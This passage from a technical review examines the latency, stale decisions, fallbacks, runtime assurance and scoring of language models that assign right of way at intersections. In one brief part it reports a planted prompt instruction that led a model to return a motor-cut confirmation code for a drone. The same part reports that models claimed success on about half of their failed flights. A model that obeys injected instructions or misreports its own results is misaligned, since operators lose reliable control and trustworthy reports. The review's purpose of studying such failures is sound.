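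It isn't clear how much the fading contributed. Without fading, choosing the current path closest to the model's old choice already reduced takeovers to 1.74. In a simulation with a 2-second delay, the robot's average position error was slightly higher with fading (3.49 metres) than without it (3.46 metres). Peng and colleagues point out that their simulated model was never wrong and never reversed its advice, so old advice stayed useful. They describe fading as insurance against changes in the real world, but they report no real-world run of the same method without it.

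Reducing the weight of advice as it ages suits a choice among many similar paths. This is harder with roles, because there is no role halfway between CLEAR and YIELD. An intersection would need a second controller that scores the possible sets of roles, so that the model's advice could influence the choice while it was still recent.

### Plans with their own conditions

A model can also state in advance what would make its decision invalid. *Steins; Gate Drive* (Qiu and Schotten, 2026) tests this in a highway simulator. The model picks a plan for the next few seconds and attaches conditions to it, for example that the gap in front must stay above 12 metres, or that the car must abandon the plan if a collision is less than 2 seconds away. At every step, software checks whether the plan has run out, a required condition has failed, an abort condition has been met, or the traffic has drifted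 too far from the forecast. If so, a fixed scoring rule chooses the action and the software asks the model for a new plan.

They tested plans of different lengths with GPT-5.4 mini and calculated an "effective lag", the time the model calls take minus the length of the plan.

| Length of plan | 1 s | 2 s | 4 s | 8 s | 12 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective lag | +3.07 s | +1.97 s | −0.01 s | −3.98 s | −7.79 s |
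| Average speed | 73.4 km/h | 70.2 km/h | 68.7 km/h | 67.1 km/h | 50.0 km/h |

The lag falls as plans get longer almost entirely because it is defined as model time minus the length of the plan. Model time is about 4 seconds in every column. A 4-second plan lasts just long enough to cover the calls it needs. Longer plans made the car more cautious, and with 12-second plans it drove about a third slower than with 1-second plans.

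The car didn't crash at any of these settings, but each result comes from only ten runs of 20 steps, and the same model didn't crash without stored plans either. Qiu and Schotten credit the validity and abort conditions with keeping the car safe, but they never switched those conditions off, so the experiment can't show this. The conditions can also refer only to the gap in front, the time to a collision and the drift from the forecast, so no condition can be written for an approaching ambulance.

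### Checking again and passing on news

Software can also compare the current state with the one observed earlier, just before it acts. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied this to AI agents that operate web pages, cancelling an action if a relevant part of the page had changed. This left a gap on the order of a tenth of a second between check and action, instead of the seconds that the model needs to plan. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) merged the check and the action into one operation, which cut the average gap from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds. Together with two other measures, this lowered the share of runs with a vulnerable gap only from 12% to 8%, because the method failed to recognise most of the pairs of steps that needed merging.

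At 50 km/h, a car travels 1.4 metres in a tenth of a second, so the remaining gap would hardly matter at an intersection. The difficulty is deciding which changes should cancel the roles. If any change did, the program would cancel all of them, since every moving car has a new position. With LIDSA, a program can decide by applying the written rules to the new state. If only the model can judge the decision, checking it again requires another slow call.

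*Fresh at Decision, Stale at Action* (Merimi, Bakkali and Sakat, 2026) proposes sending new information to decisions that have already been made but take effect much later. In one of its examples, an assistant picks a restaurant at 13:05 for dinner at 20:30. At 18:40, the electricity company announces that it will cut the power from a substation. The notice doesn't mention the restaurant, but the substation supplies its district.

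They record six times for each decision: when someone wrote the evidence, when the system last verified it, when the model decided, the last moment for a revision, when the action happens, and when the outcome becomes known. If a fact changes at a constant average rate λ, the chance that it still holds at the time of action is at most

e^(−λ × (time of action − time of decision))

however fresh the evidence was. Suppose something overturns a right-of-way decision once a minute on average. Then at most 92% of decisions are still valid after 5 seconds and 61% after 30, even with perfect sensors. Only information that arrives after the decision can improve on this.

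In this system, when the model makes a decision, it also lists "watch conditions", the events that would spoil the plan. Software matches each new notice against these lists and prompts the model to reconsider any decisions the notice affects. The main test had 128 invented decisions, half of which should have changed. The table shows the results for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The misleading notices mention something in the decision's background that has no bearing on the plan.

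| What the software matches notices against | Decisive notices delivered | Misleading notices delivered, of 96 | Correct final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0 | 50.0% |
| The text of the decision | 62% | 17 | 78.9% |
| Watch conditions as well | 92% | 20 | 91.4% |
| All background facts as well | 100% | 89 | 93.0% |

Weaker models gained much less, because they also dropped decisions that were still right. Ministral 8B reached only 61.7% with watch conditions. When told of a disruption that would end before the activity began, it abandoned the plan every time, while Claude never did. The news streams were synthetic, and the delays of three hours to three days left plenty of time to ask the model again. There is often too little time for that at an intersection, but software could still match new events against a short list, such as an emergency vehicle appearing on a conflicting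 approach, and withdraw the roles without waiting for the model.

### How old a role can be in LIDSA

The program calls the model every 30 seconds, and the model takes 1.6 seconds on average to answer. If every set of roles comes straight from the model, the observation behind the current roles is therefore 31.6 seconds old just before a new answer arrives. A car at the speed limit crosses the 400-metre zone in less time than that. If a call takes nearly the full 30 seconds allowed before the timeout, the observation behind the current roles is nearly 60 seconds old when the new answer arrives.

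Stored roles can be far older. LIDSA's table never drops an entry, so a role can be almost an hour old by the end of a simulated hour, and in permanent operation there would be no limit to its age. The program reuses an entry only when its signature matches the current traffic, and the precedence rules don't change from one minute to the next, so an old entry is as good as a new one if the signature contains everything that affects the decision. But the published signature appears to leave out the vehicles' manoeuvres, which also affect the decision.

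The time since the program last compared the signature with the traffic matters more, and the study doesn't report how often it does this. The published counts of calls and reuses imply about 24 lookups in an hour of low traffic, 1,600 at medium traffic and 980 at high traffic. The program evidently doesn't look up roles every second, which would give 3,600 lookups, or every 30 seconds, which would give 120. It's unclear why it would look them up less often at high traffic than at medium traffic.

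Every second, the program updates each vehicle's distance, the time at which the approach with right of way will be clear, and the speeds of the yielding and following cars. It does this without reconsidering which vehicle should go first, and the updated values can make an outdated role dangerous.

In the running example, the eastern car slows to 37 km/h so that it arrives just as the ambulance leaves. Suppose an ordinary car follows 60 metres behind the ambulance. When the ambulance crosses the stop line, the ordinary car becomes the leading vehicle on the northern approach, which still has CLEAR. The eastern car is now 10.2 metres from the line. By the published formulas, it has to wait for the ordinary car, which will take 5.3 seconds to clear the junction. The eastern car's new speed would be 10.2 / 5.3 = 1.9 metres per second, below the minimum of 3, so the program orders it to stop.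 But at 37 km/h it needs 11.5 metres to stop, so it ends up just past the line with the other car approaching.

A new decision at that moment could have let the eastern car go first. LIDSA may have a rule that ends a role once the vehicle it was meant for has crossed, but Lakas and colleagues don't describe one. They also don't say whether the program stores a late answer under the signature of the traffic sent to the model or the traffic present when the answer arrives. If it uses the later traffic, one slow call could attach the wrong roles to a signature for the rest of the hour.

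It's also unclear how out of date the model's answers were in the traffic simulation, because the study reports latency only in real time. The model calls ran in the background while the simulator advanced in steps of one simulated second, and simulators can run much faster than real time. If a simulated second took a tenth of a real one, a 1.6-second call would have lasted 16 simulated seconds, and LIDSA would have performed well despite very old answers. If the simulator ran slower than real time, the answers were fresher than they would be on a road.

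Shraga and colleagues recommend that every approval carry a record of the state and action it covers, the time of the observation, a rule for when it expires or needs another check, and a fallback. For a set of roles, the record could name the leading vehicle on each approach and its manoeuvre. The program would then look up the roles again whenever one of these changed or an emergency vehicle appeared. Checking for these changes would mean comparing a few fields once a second.

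The replay test would show whether that is enough. A tester can log the traffic every second and have a short checking program compare each set of roles the main program used with the precedence rules, applied to the traffic 1, 2, 5, 10 and 30 seconds later. Fresh and stored roles need separate counts because they go out of date for different reasons. The checking program should accept every set of roles that the rules allow. Otherwise, in a tie, it would count the model's choice as stale whenever its own choice was different.

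## What acts when no usable answer arrives

Sometimes the model gives no usable decision because the call times out, the provider returns a refusal or the JSON is cut off. The cars keep moving, so another part of the system has to decide what they do.

### Five kinds of fallback

Each common fallback works in some situations at the intersection and fails in others.

| Fallback | What happens | Safe case | Dangerous case |
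|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the last decision | The current roles stay in force | The ambulance with CLEAR is still approaching and nothing else has changed | An ambulance has just appeared on an approach that has YIELD |
| Conservative default | Every vehicle stops | All vehicles can still stop before the line | A car is already crossing |
| Simple rule | A short program applies the written precedence order | The order covers the situation | Two ambulances approach on crossing paths, which the order doesn't cover |
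| Retry | The program sends the request again | The call failed within a second and the cars are 400 metres away | The eastern car had 7.1 seconds, and the failed call took 5 of them |
| Ask a person | An operator assigns the roles | The traffic is standing still and can wait | The cars are seconds from the line |

Retrying can also make an overload worse. If 56 intersections share a slow server and all of them repeat their requests, the server has twice as many to answer.

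The fallback can depend on the type of failure. *Agentic AI-RAN* (2026), a design for controlling mobile phone networks, keeps the last validated plan running when the language model times out. If the model answers but its output breaks a limit, the software rejects the output and applies conservative defaults. It logs timeouts and rejections for later review.

### When stopping is dangerous

*A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) calls a system fail-safe if it causes no damage when a fault occurs. The load balancer that Chauhan and Pendyala tested comes close, because it keeps distributing requests without a model. With models below roughly 3 billion active parameters, it sometimes produced more errors than with no model, so running without one is a sensible fallback for this system.

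Ordering every car to stop can be dangerous at an intersection. Suppose the eastern car is crossing the stop line at 37 km/h when an answer fails and the program orders every car to stop. The car needs about 11.5 metres to stop and the junction is 12 metres across, so it stops in the ambulance's path, blocking almost the whole junction. If it had kept going, it would have been clear in 1.7 seconds. At the braking rate in LIDSA's simulation, any car that starts braking as it enters at less than about 44 km/h will stop at least partly inside the junction.

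Under a better default, cars that can still stop before the line do so, and the others clear the junction, much as drivers do at a yellow light.

In *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control*, Ramos Silva and Burke (2026) had language models fly drones through a server that checks every command. A model can order the drone to land or return home at any time, but the server requires confirmation before cutting the motors, because the drone would fall. When its data about the drone is out of date, the server rejects commands that start a movement but still accepts those that bring the drone back to safety.

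### What LIDSA does

LIDSA holds the latest roles while a call is pending, and after 30 seconds it gives CLEAR to every approach within 200 metres.

The holding period affects more of the traffic that the call was about than the CLEAR order does. A car at the speed limit covers the 400 metres to the stop line in 28.8 seconds, so any car in view when the call went out that didn't have to slow down crosses before the timeout, under roles the model had assigned to earlier traffic. The CLEAR order mostly applies to cars that arrive later.

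Lakas and colleagues don't explain why they chose CLEAR. It keeps traffic moving, and it is harmless when only one approach is occupied. With an ambulance 150 metres away to the north and a car to the east, both travelling at the speed limit, the outcome depends on the car's distance from the junction. If the car is 120 metres away, as in the running example, it leaves the junction 0.9 seconds before the ambulance enters. If it is between 133 and 168 metres away, both vehicles are in the junction at once. A car at a random point in the last 200 metres has a 17.5% chance of being in that range.

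The watchdog divides the junction into tiles and checks them once a second. If two vehicles on conflicting paths occupy the same tile, it slows the later one to 2 metres per second until the tile is clear. Lakas and colleagues write that this prevents collisions even when the model assigns the wrong roles.

As described, the watchdog acts too late for cars at normal speed. Slowing from 50 km/h to 2 metres per second takes 2.6 seconds and 21 metres, and by then the two cars are already in the same tile. A check once a second can also miss them, because if the tiles are 3 metres wide, as in the study's version of AIM, a car at the speed limit occupies one for less than 0.6 seconds. The watchdog has a better chance with two jammed queues moving under SHARE at about 6 metres per second, where slowing down takes 3.6 metres. It might also work at full speed if it predicted which tiles the cars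 were about to enter, but the description doesn't mention this.

The simulations did not test the CLEAR fallback, because none of the roughly 450 model calls failed. At Kimi K2's benchmark parse rate of 95%, about six of the 118 calls in an hour of heavy traffic would have returned unreadable output. The study counts invalid output as a fallback but specifies an action only for timeouts, so it isn't clear what the program would have done in those cases.

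### Testing a fallback by causing failures

An engineer can test a fallback by deliberately causing the failure, which is called fault injection. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) describes a fault-injection program that sits between an AI agent and the tools it calls. For each call, the program reads the request, may alter or delay the response, and logs what it did. Its random choices start from a seed, so a tester can repeat the same schedule of faults. One setting passes everything through unchanged, so the tester can check that the program itself doesn't disturb the system.

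At the intersection, the injector would sit between the control program and the model.

| Injected fault | Example | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Missing answer | The reply never comes | The fallback starts at the deadline |
| Late answer | The reply comes one second after the fallback has started | The program discards it, or checks it against the current traffic before using it |
| Malformed answer | The JSON ends after `"east":` | The parser rejects it, and the fallback starts without waiting for the deadline |
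| Answer to an earlier request | Roles for the previous traffic arrive | The program notices the mismatch and discards them |
| Readable but wrong answer | CLEAR and YIELD change places | A safety check blocks the roles, because the parser can't detect the error |

The timing of a fault matters as much as its type. Faults are probably hardest for LIDSA to handle in the seconds after an ambulance appears, whenever a car is inside the junction, and at the start of a run, when its table of stored roles is empty. For each fault, the tester should record how soon the fallback started, how hard the cars braked and whether conflicting vehicles were in the junction at the same time.

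*SIGMA* (2026) reports a test in which a traffic controller had a set probability of losing its language model for an entire simulation run. The average result is therefore a weighted mix of runs with and without the model. This shows how much performance drops under the fallback, but the test doesn't cover switching to the fallback during a run, when cars are already following the model's roles.

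*Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) injects faults at individual steps, with a probability of up to 50% per step, so longer tasks have more of them. At 10% per step, 65% of ten-step tasks would have at least one fault. During an outage, every call may fail for several minutes. Separate random faults imitate this poorly, so an outage needs its own test.

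Readable but wrong answers may do the most harm. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) tested agents on a tax task. Injected timeouts and tool outages mostly left accuracy unchanged, while injected false content lowered it in every configuration. A defect in the test software made the first batch of timeout tests unusable, so it is worth checking the log to confirm that each fault occurred.

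*Alpha* (2026), a test system for robots controlled by language models, compares runs with matching seeds to isolate the effect of a fault. But a language model may answer differently even when the simulator's seed is the same. At the intersection, the tester can avoid this by recording the model's answers once, replaying them in both runs and changing only the answer under test.

### A simple controller that can overrule a complex one

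Simplex is an engineering pattern from the 1990s for using a complex component that nobody can fully verify. That component normally runs the system, and a simple, verified one takes over before the complex one can cause harm.

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with the example of sorting a list. Engineers have verified a slow sorting program but not a fast one. They let the fast program rearrange the items, but not add, delete or change any. A verified checker then confirms that the list is in order, which is much easier than sorting it. If the fast program is late or the check fails, the slow program sorts the list. The result is always correct, even if a person does the sorting in place of the fast program.

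Control systems often can't check whether a command is correct, so Simplex checks the state that the command would lead to. If the simple controller could still keep the system safe starting from that state, the command goes ahead, even if it isn't the best one. The Boeing 777 has a complex flight controller and a simpler one based on the Boeing 747's control laws, which had been in use for over 25 years. Under the complex controller, the aircraft should stay within the conditions that the simpler one can handle.

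The backup can be an action other than stopping. In Auto GCAS, a system that prevents aircraft from flying into the ground, it is a fixed roll-and-pull manoeuvre, according to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021).

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines a state as admissible if it meets all the safety constraints, and as recoverable if the simple controller, starting from there, can keep the system in recoverable states. The system has to switch to the simple controller while the state is still recoverable, so engineers usually add a margin for how far the system can move before the next check.

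For a car at the intersection, the simple controller could be full braking. At the speed limit, the car needs 21.4 metres to stop, and it travels another 13.9 metres in the second before the next check. If the car doesn't have a confirmed right of way when it is 35.3 metres from the line, the program has to brake immediately. LIDSA's watchdog waits until two cars are in the same tile, by which time neither can stop before the junction. It is an emergency measure and doesn't provide the guarantee that Simplex does.

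Sha says to verify that faults in the complex component cannot corrupt the simple one, that the simple component runs on time, and that it works correctly despite every fault the design allows for. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the guarantee holds only if the simple controller and the switching logic run in every control cycle, so an operating system crash can remove it. LIDSA's watchdog doesn't depend on the model, but it seems to run in the same control loop as everything else.

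### What Simplex assures when the complex part is a language model

Simplex requires very little of the complex component, so a language model can serve as that component. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes this arrangement for systems whose learned parts are too complex to verify completely.

*Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) works out when the safety guarantee holds for any model. It considers a gate, which is software that admits or rejects each proposed action, with a verified fallback for rejections. A common design tests proposals one at a time, so the risk builds up over repeated proposals. If the test wrongly admits 5% of dangerous proposals and its errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 40% after ten dangerous proposals and 92% after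 fifty. Software that asks the model again after every rejection can therefore weaken a safety check that works well on single answers, even if the model isn't malicious.

The gate can solve this by computing the full set of safe actions from the observed state, using nothing the model has written, and accepting only proposals from that set. The risk then depends on whether the set contains a dangerous action, not on how many attempts the model makes. This is practical at the intersection, where a program can check all 81 possible sets of roles in advance.

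The probability of a safety violation over many decisions is at most the sum of each decision's risk of an unsafe set, plus the risk that the safety argument for the fallback is wrong. LIDSA made about 1,600 role decisions in an hour at medium traffic. For the risks of an unsafe set to total less than 1% over that hour, the average per decision would have to be below about six in a million.

The model must also be unable to bypass the gate. Before cutting a drone's motors, the server built by Ramos Silva and Burke sends the model a warning and a one-time code, and acts only if the model returns the code. When the researchers planted an instruction in the prompt to cut the motors, Grok 4.20 with reasoning off returned the code in all ten trials, and the server carried out the command, each time with the drone on the ground. The server's geofence, a boundary the drone may not cross, doesn't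 depend on the model's reply. It blocked the command in all 62 trials in which a model tried to send the drone outside.

A gate is also limited by its sensors. Suppose a car hasn't announced whether it will turn left, and CLEAR is safe only if it goes straight on. The gate gets the same sensor data in both cases, so if it admits CLEAR at most 1% of the time when the car turns, it also admits CLEAR at most 1% of the time when the car goes straight. Wan and colleagues prove a general version of this limit, which better reasoning by the model can't remove.

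Simplex also does not assure that the decisions are good. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that such filters mostly check for collisions, road limits and feasible manoeuvres, not whether a command still lets the vehicle complete its mission. A gate that only prevents collisions would let a model make the ambulance wait for every car. If the gate rejected every proposal from the model, the intersection would be safe, but the fallback would be making all the decisions.

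### Rules for admitting industrial advice

ADMITBench, the framework by Misra and colleagues, applies a similar separation when testing advice for industrial plants. Fixed rules for a particular plant judge the recommended action, however good the model's explanation sounds. The recommendation has to pass five checks:

1. The record of the recommendation is complete and valid.
2. The evidence is available, current and consistent with the state of the plant.
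3. The model has understood the hazard well enough to justify the action, or has passed the decision on to someone else.
4. The action is within the model's authority and follows the plant's procedures.
5. The predicted physical consequences are acceptable over a set period. The plant's rules fix its minimum length, so the model can't ignore delayed harm.

A recommendation that fails any of these checks gets no score, so a helpful explanation can't make up for a forbidden action. The framework ranks the rest by usefulness and records the reasons for each verdict.

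A model can validly ask for verification, hold or escalate to a person when the evidence is poor or it lacks authority. It can therefore pass with an incomplete diagnosis if it recommends a safe hold, but it fails if it recommends something it isn't allowed to do, even if its diagnosis is right. One test case, for a distillation column, requires escalation.

Misra and colleagues want unparseable responses reported separately, because nobody can reliably check or audit advice that software can't interpret. The number of such responses needs to appear next to the average score, because a system that often produces them can still score well if the average covers only admissible recommendations.

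So far, the framework covers two plant settings, both written by the same team, and Misra and colleagues haven't published results for any model.

### Where the model belongs

One position is that the model should set general policy and not make individual decisions. *When Do LLM Agents Help?* (Zakerian, 2026) simulates vehicles that send computing tasks, such as obstacle detection, to roadside servers. A fixed program assigns every task to a server. Once every 40 tasks, Claude Haiku adjusts the program's settings, such as whether to drop less urgent tasks that can't finish in time. If the new settings are late, the program keeps the previous ones or uses its defaults.

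Under steady load, the model didn't improve results. During a surge of urgent tasks, it raised the share completed on time from 75.7% to 76.3%, while a perfect schedule would have reached about 83%. The gain was statistically significant, and a simpler adaptive method didn't match it. But the model took 3.0 seconds to answer on average, and Zakerian acknowledges that its settings would often arrive too late at realistic rates. The surge test doesn't seem to have included this delay, so the real gain could be smaller.

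Ramos Silva and Burke give the model a larger role, letting it interpret the operator's request and issue high-level commands. But they conclude that independent, deterministic mechanisms should handle safe stopping and emergency shutdown. A model typically took between 0.6 and 3.1 seconds per step, with no upper limit, while the server's checks added about 0.12 milliseconds. When told to hover for about ten seconds, the models came within two seconds of the target in only 26 of 110 trials.

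They also found that the models reported success after 62 of 124 failed flights, so a control system can't rely on the model to signal when a fallback is needed. The researchers wrote the safety tests themselves and ran most of them in simulation, with a few real flights inside netted cages.

The same study supports leaving the model out when the task is fixed in advance. An ordinary script passed all eight missions it flew on one type of autopilot, faster than the models and with exact timing. The models were more useful when the instructions left details unspecified. They succeeded in 37 of 51 trials when asked to find the nearest hospital on a map, fly there and return.

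LIDSA's right-of-way decisions are closer to the script's missions than to the hospital flight. A short program that applies the written precedence order would be a much better fallback than assigning CLEAR to everyone. It could also assign the roles in ordinary traffic, leaving the model only the cases the order doesn't settle. Those cases would still need a preset answer in case the model didn't reply in time.

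## Scoring correctness, format and timing together

Suppose an engineer has tested two models for the intersection. One is more accurate, and the other is faster and rarely gets the format wrong. To choose between them, the engineer has to combine the results by adding them up with weights, setting a minimum for each property, or scoring the action the system executed.

### LIDSA's weighted score

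Lakas and colleagues used weights. Their composite score is

S = 0.40 × L + 0.30 × logic accuracy + 0.20 × role safety + 0.10 × parse rate

where L is the latency score:

L = max(0, 1 − mean latency / 5 s)

They also disqualify any model with logic accuracy below 50%, whatever its total.

Under this formula, answering one second faster adds 8 points, as much as a 27-percentage-point gain in logic accuracy. A hypothetical model could answer instantly, always in valid JSON, and never give CLEAR to two conflicting approaches, but assign the right roles only 60% of the time. In the other 40% of cases, it might make an ambulance wait for a car. It would still score 0.40 + 0.18 + 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.88, or 88%, more than the 87.1% that the same formula gives Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the best of the five real models.

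None of the five published scores matches the stated formula. The table compares them with the results of that formula and of two variants. The first variant uses the 10-second latency limit mentioned earlier. The second, which comes almost as close to the published scores, halves the weight on latency to 20% and scales up the other three weights to compensate.

| Model | Published | Stated formula | 10-second limit | Latency weight of 20% |
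|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 93.3 | 87.1 | 93.4 | 93.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92.1 | 84.7 | 92.3 | 92.3 |
| GPT-4o | 88.9 | 78.6 | 89.2 | 89.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87.3 | 75.8 | 87.7 | 87.6 |
| Kimi K2 | 75.7 | 56.1 | 75.4 | 74.8 |
| Invented instant model, 60% accurate | – | 88.0 | 88.0 | 84.0 |

The mismatch doesn't change the order of the five real models, but it would change the rank of the instant model, which comes first under the stated formula, fourth with the 10-second limit and fifth with the lower weight. An operator scoring a new model against the published figures wouldn't know which formula to use.

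The score does not include determinism, and its components overlap. Kimi K2's parse rate and role safety are both exactly 95.0%, which suggests that an unreadable answer counts as a failure on both. If it also counts as a failure on logic accuracy, a model with 5% unreadable answers loses 3 points instead of the half point implied by the 10% weight on parse rate.

### Other weights and other averages

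No measurement can settle what the weights should be. *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs* (2026) offers seven sets of weights for different uses. Efficiency gets 3% of the weight for medical triage and 50% for small devices. Agreement between repeated answers gets 25% for legal work but only 5% in the set called "Safety Priority", which seems too low for decisions at an intersection.

A tester can at least check whether the conclusion still holds when the weights change. *Case-Aware LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation for Enterprise-Scale RAG Systems* (2026) does this for a weighted sum of eight ratings. The ranking on long queries stayed the same with equal weights and with more weight on finding the right documents, and the scores typically moved by less than 3%.

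LIDSA's ranking of the five real models passes a similar check. Their order stays the same with equal weights, and Gemini 2.5 Flash would overtake Flash Lite only if logic accuracy had almost 13 times the weight of latency. But four of these models hardly differ except in speed, and the result doesn't extend to the instant model, which drops from first to third when the weights are equal.

Another option is to change the kind of average, so that a strong result can't make up for a very weak one. *DialFork* (2026), a test of conversational agents, uses a weighted geometric mean, which raises each result to the power of its weight and multiplies them:

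S = d₁^(w₁) × d₂^(w₂) × … × d_n^(w_n)

If any result is zero, the total is zero. With LIDSA's weights and 5-second limit, Kimi K2 would score zero because its average latency is just over 5 seconds, even though two-thirds of its calls were on time. The instant model would still come first, with 85.8% against 85.6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, because a 60% result isn't low enough to incur a large penalty.

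*CrypFormBench* (2026), which tests models on the formal analysis of cryptographic schemes, takes the harmonic mean, 2xy / (x + y), of the share of outputs that software can parse (x) and their accuracy (y). A model with a 100% parse rate and 10% accuracy scores 18%, compared with 55% under an ordinary average. This is a better way to combine format and correctness, but like the other methods, it starts from separate averages and ignores which failures happened on the same call.

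### Minimum requirements

Setting a minimum requirement for each property prevents a high score on one from making up for a low score on another. LIDSA requires only 50% logic accuracy, which is far too low to protect an ambulance. A stricter set of requirements for the same benchmark might be at least 95% logic accuracy, no unreadable answers and at most one late call out of 67. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and GPT-4o would pass, but Gemini 2.5 Flash, the most accurate of the five models, would fail because it had two late calls. Sharp limits always produce results like this, so they should be based on what road safety requires, not on the models' scores.

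A model can also pass each requirement separately while meeting all three on a smaller share of calls. Suppose 95% of its answers are correct, 95% are readable and 95% are on time. If the same calls fail all three tests, 95% of calls are usable. If no call fails more than one test, only 85% are. The requirement should therefore apply to the share of all calls that pass all three tests.

Even that share counts all failures equally. A late answer changes nothing on the road if the current roles are already right, but if an ambulance has just appeared, it may have to stop. To distinguish these cases, the score has to include what the fallback did.

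### Scoring the action that ran

Delivered value is the benefit of the action that the system executed. If the model's answer is valid and on time, that action is the model's. Otherwise it is the fallback. Barazandeh and colleagues measure the model's contribution as its gain over the fallback:

v = value of the model's action − value of the fallback

An answer that agrees with the fallback has zero gain, even if it is quick, readable and correct. An answer that is worse than the fallback has negative gain, so the outcome is better if it arrives too late to be used.

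The model's contribution at the intersection therefore depends on what would have happened without it. If the fallback were a short program that applied LIDSA's written precedence rules, the model couldn't improve on it in the states those rules settle, because the program would already be right.

### Why separate averages mislead

Most test reports give an on-time rate and an average answer quality. Multiplying the two predicts delivered value only if late answers are as good on average as on-time ones.

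Let π be the share of all answers that are valid. For each valid answer, let T be 1 if it is on time and 0 if it is late, and let v be its gain over the fallback. Writing E for the average over valid answers, the gain that the model delivers per call is π E[Tv]. The product of the separate averages is π E[T] E[v]. The prediction is therefore too high by

B = π (E[T] E[v] − E[Tv]) = −π Cov(T, v)

Cov is the covariance, which is negative when the answers that arrive on time tend to be the less valuable ones.

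The formula becomes easier to read because T can only be 0 or 1. Let t be the share of valid answers that are on time, and let v_on and v_late be the average gains of the two groups. Then E[v] = t v_on + (1 − t) v_late, and E[Tv] = t v_on. Substituting these gives

B = π t (1 − t) (v_late − v_on)

The error is zero if every valid answer is on time, if none is, or if both groups are worth the same.

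Barazandeh and colleagues give an example in which all answers are valid and half are on time. The average gain is 0.2, so multiplying the separate averages gives an expected gain of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 per call. But the on-time answers gain only 0.05 on average, while the late ones would have gained 0.35 if they had been on time. The actual gain per call is therefore 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025, a quarter of the expected gain. The formula gives the same shortfall, 0.5 × 0.5 × (0.35 − 0.05) = 0.075.

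This could easily happen at an intersection. A model that reasons before answering may take longest when two ambulances are on crossing paths, and a simple fallback is also most likely to do badly in that case.

### A replay of 1,200 decisions

To test whether the error occurs in practice, Barazandeh and colleagues again had Claude Haiku 5.5 accept or reject simulated laboratory samples based on noisy measurements. They had specified how the samples and noise were generated, so they could calculate p, the probability that a sample was good given its measurements. Accepting a sample had an expected gain of 2p − 1 over rejecting it. The fallback was to reject.

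The researchers gave the model each of the 1,200 samples twice, once for a direct answer and once with reasoning at low effort. The prompt allowed 60 seconds both times, and all 2,400 answers were valid. The researchers then applied shorter deadlines to the recorded arrival times and replaced each late answer with a rejection. They left the other answers unchanged, so only timing could change the result.

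| Deadline | Reasoning answers on time | Their average gain | Average gain of late ones | Predicted for reasoning | Delivered by reasoning | Delivered by direct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 s | 45% | 0.051 | 0.251 | 0.047 | 0.023 | 0.049 |
| 4 s | 70% | 0.066 | 0.387 | 0.099 | 0.046 | 0.049 |
| 6 s | 90% | 0.138 | 0.359 | 0.140 | 0.123 | 0.050 |
| 10 s | 99.7% | 0.160 | 0.250 | 0.160 | 0.160 | 0.050 |

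At the 2.1-second deadline, late reasoning answers were worth about five times as much as those on time. Based on the separate averages, reasoning should have done about as well as direct answers, but it achieved less than half as much. The predictions in the table come from 12 groups of similar samples, which reduces the error. Without the grouping, the prediction for reasoning at this deadline was 0.073, more than three times the actual result, and reasoning appeared to be the better mode.

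The main test, which the researchers had planned in advance, measured how much the separate averages overstated the advantage of reasoning over direct answers at 2.1 seconds. They overstated it by 0.0241 per decision (95% confidence interval 0.0165 to 0.0317), on a scale where accepting a certainly good sample gains 1. That is half of what the direct answers gained.

The error was larger with a 4-second deadline than with a 2.1-second one. More answers were on time, but the remaining late ones were especially valuable. A tester who checks only the tightest deadline could miss the largest error.

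The fallback explains much of the pattern. Of the 1,200 reasoning answers, 969 were rejections, which added nothing beyond the fallback. The whole gain had to come from the 231 acceptances, and only 45 of those arrived within 2.1 seconds. A typical acceptance took 4.6 seconds, while a typical rejection took 2.0 seconds.

The model could choose how much to reason, and 96% of its on-time answers used no reasoning tokens. Answers with more than 400 reasoning tokens gained 0.53 on average, but none met the deadline. This doesn't prove that longer reasoning improved the answers, because the model may have reasoned longest about samples where a good decision was worth more.

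Barazandeh and colleagues repeated the replay with 300 new samples. The separate averages again overstated the advantage of reasoning, by 0.0191, with an interval of 0.0039 to 0.0341. But at the 2.1-second deadline, direct answers had been ahead by 0.025 in the first run, while reasoning was ahead by 0.025 in the second, with an interval that included zero. The evidence that separate averages are misleading is therefore much stronger than the evidence about which mode is better at that deadline.

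### How the fallback changes the result

The researchers also scored the same recorded answers under a rule that accepted the sample whenever an answer was late. This rule is unsafe because most of the samples were probably bad. The prompt didn't say what would happen after a late answer, so changing the rule couldn't have affected the answers.

With this fallback, an answer is useful only if it rejects a bad sample. Rejections tended to arrive earlier, so the useful answers were now more often on time. At 4 seconds, the separate averages now understated the advantage of reasoning by 0.059, after overstating it by 0.053 before. The repeat run showed the same reversal at 4 and 6 seconds, but the two runs disagreed at 2.1 seconds.

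Late answers also lowered the score far more. At 2.1 seconds, reasoning fell behind direct answers by 0.222 in the first run and by 0.265 in the repeat. This check wasn't planned in advance, so the exact figures deserve less weight than those from the main test, but changing the fallback alone turned a small difference between the two modes into a large one.

A model's LIDSA score under one fallback therefore doesn't carry over to another. The answers that matter most are those that tell someone to yield if the fallback gives CLEAR to every approach, and those that let someone go if the fallback stops every car. A model that is slow to assign YIELD could look good in a test where the fallback stops every car and be dangerous where the fallback gives CLEAR to every approach.

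### The best model depends on the deadline

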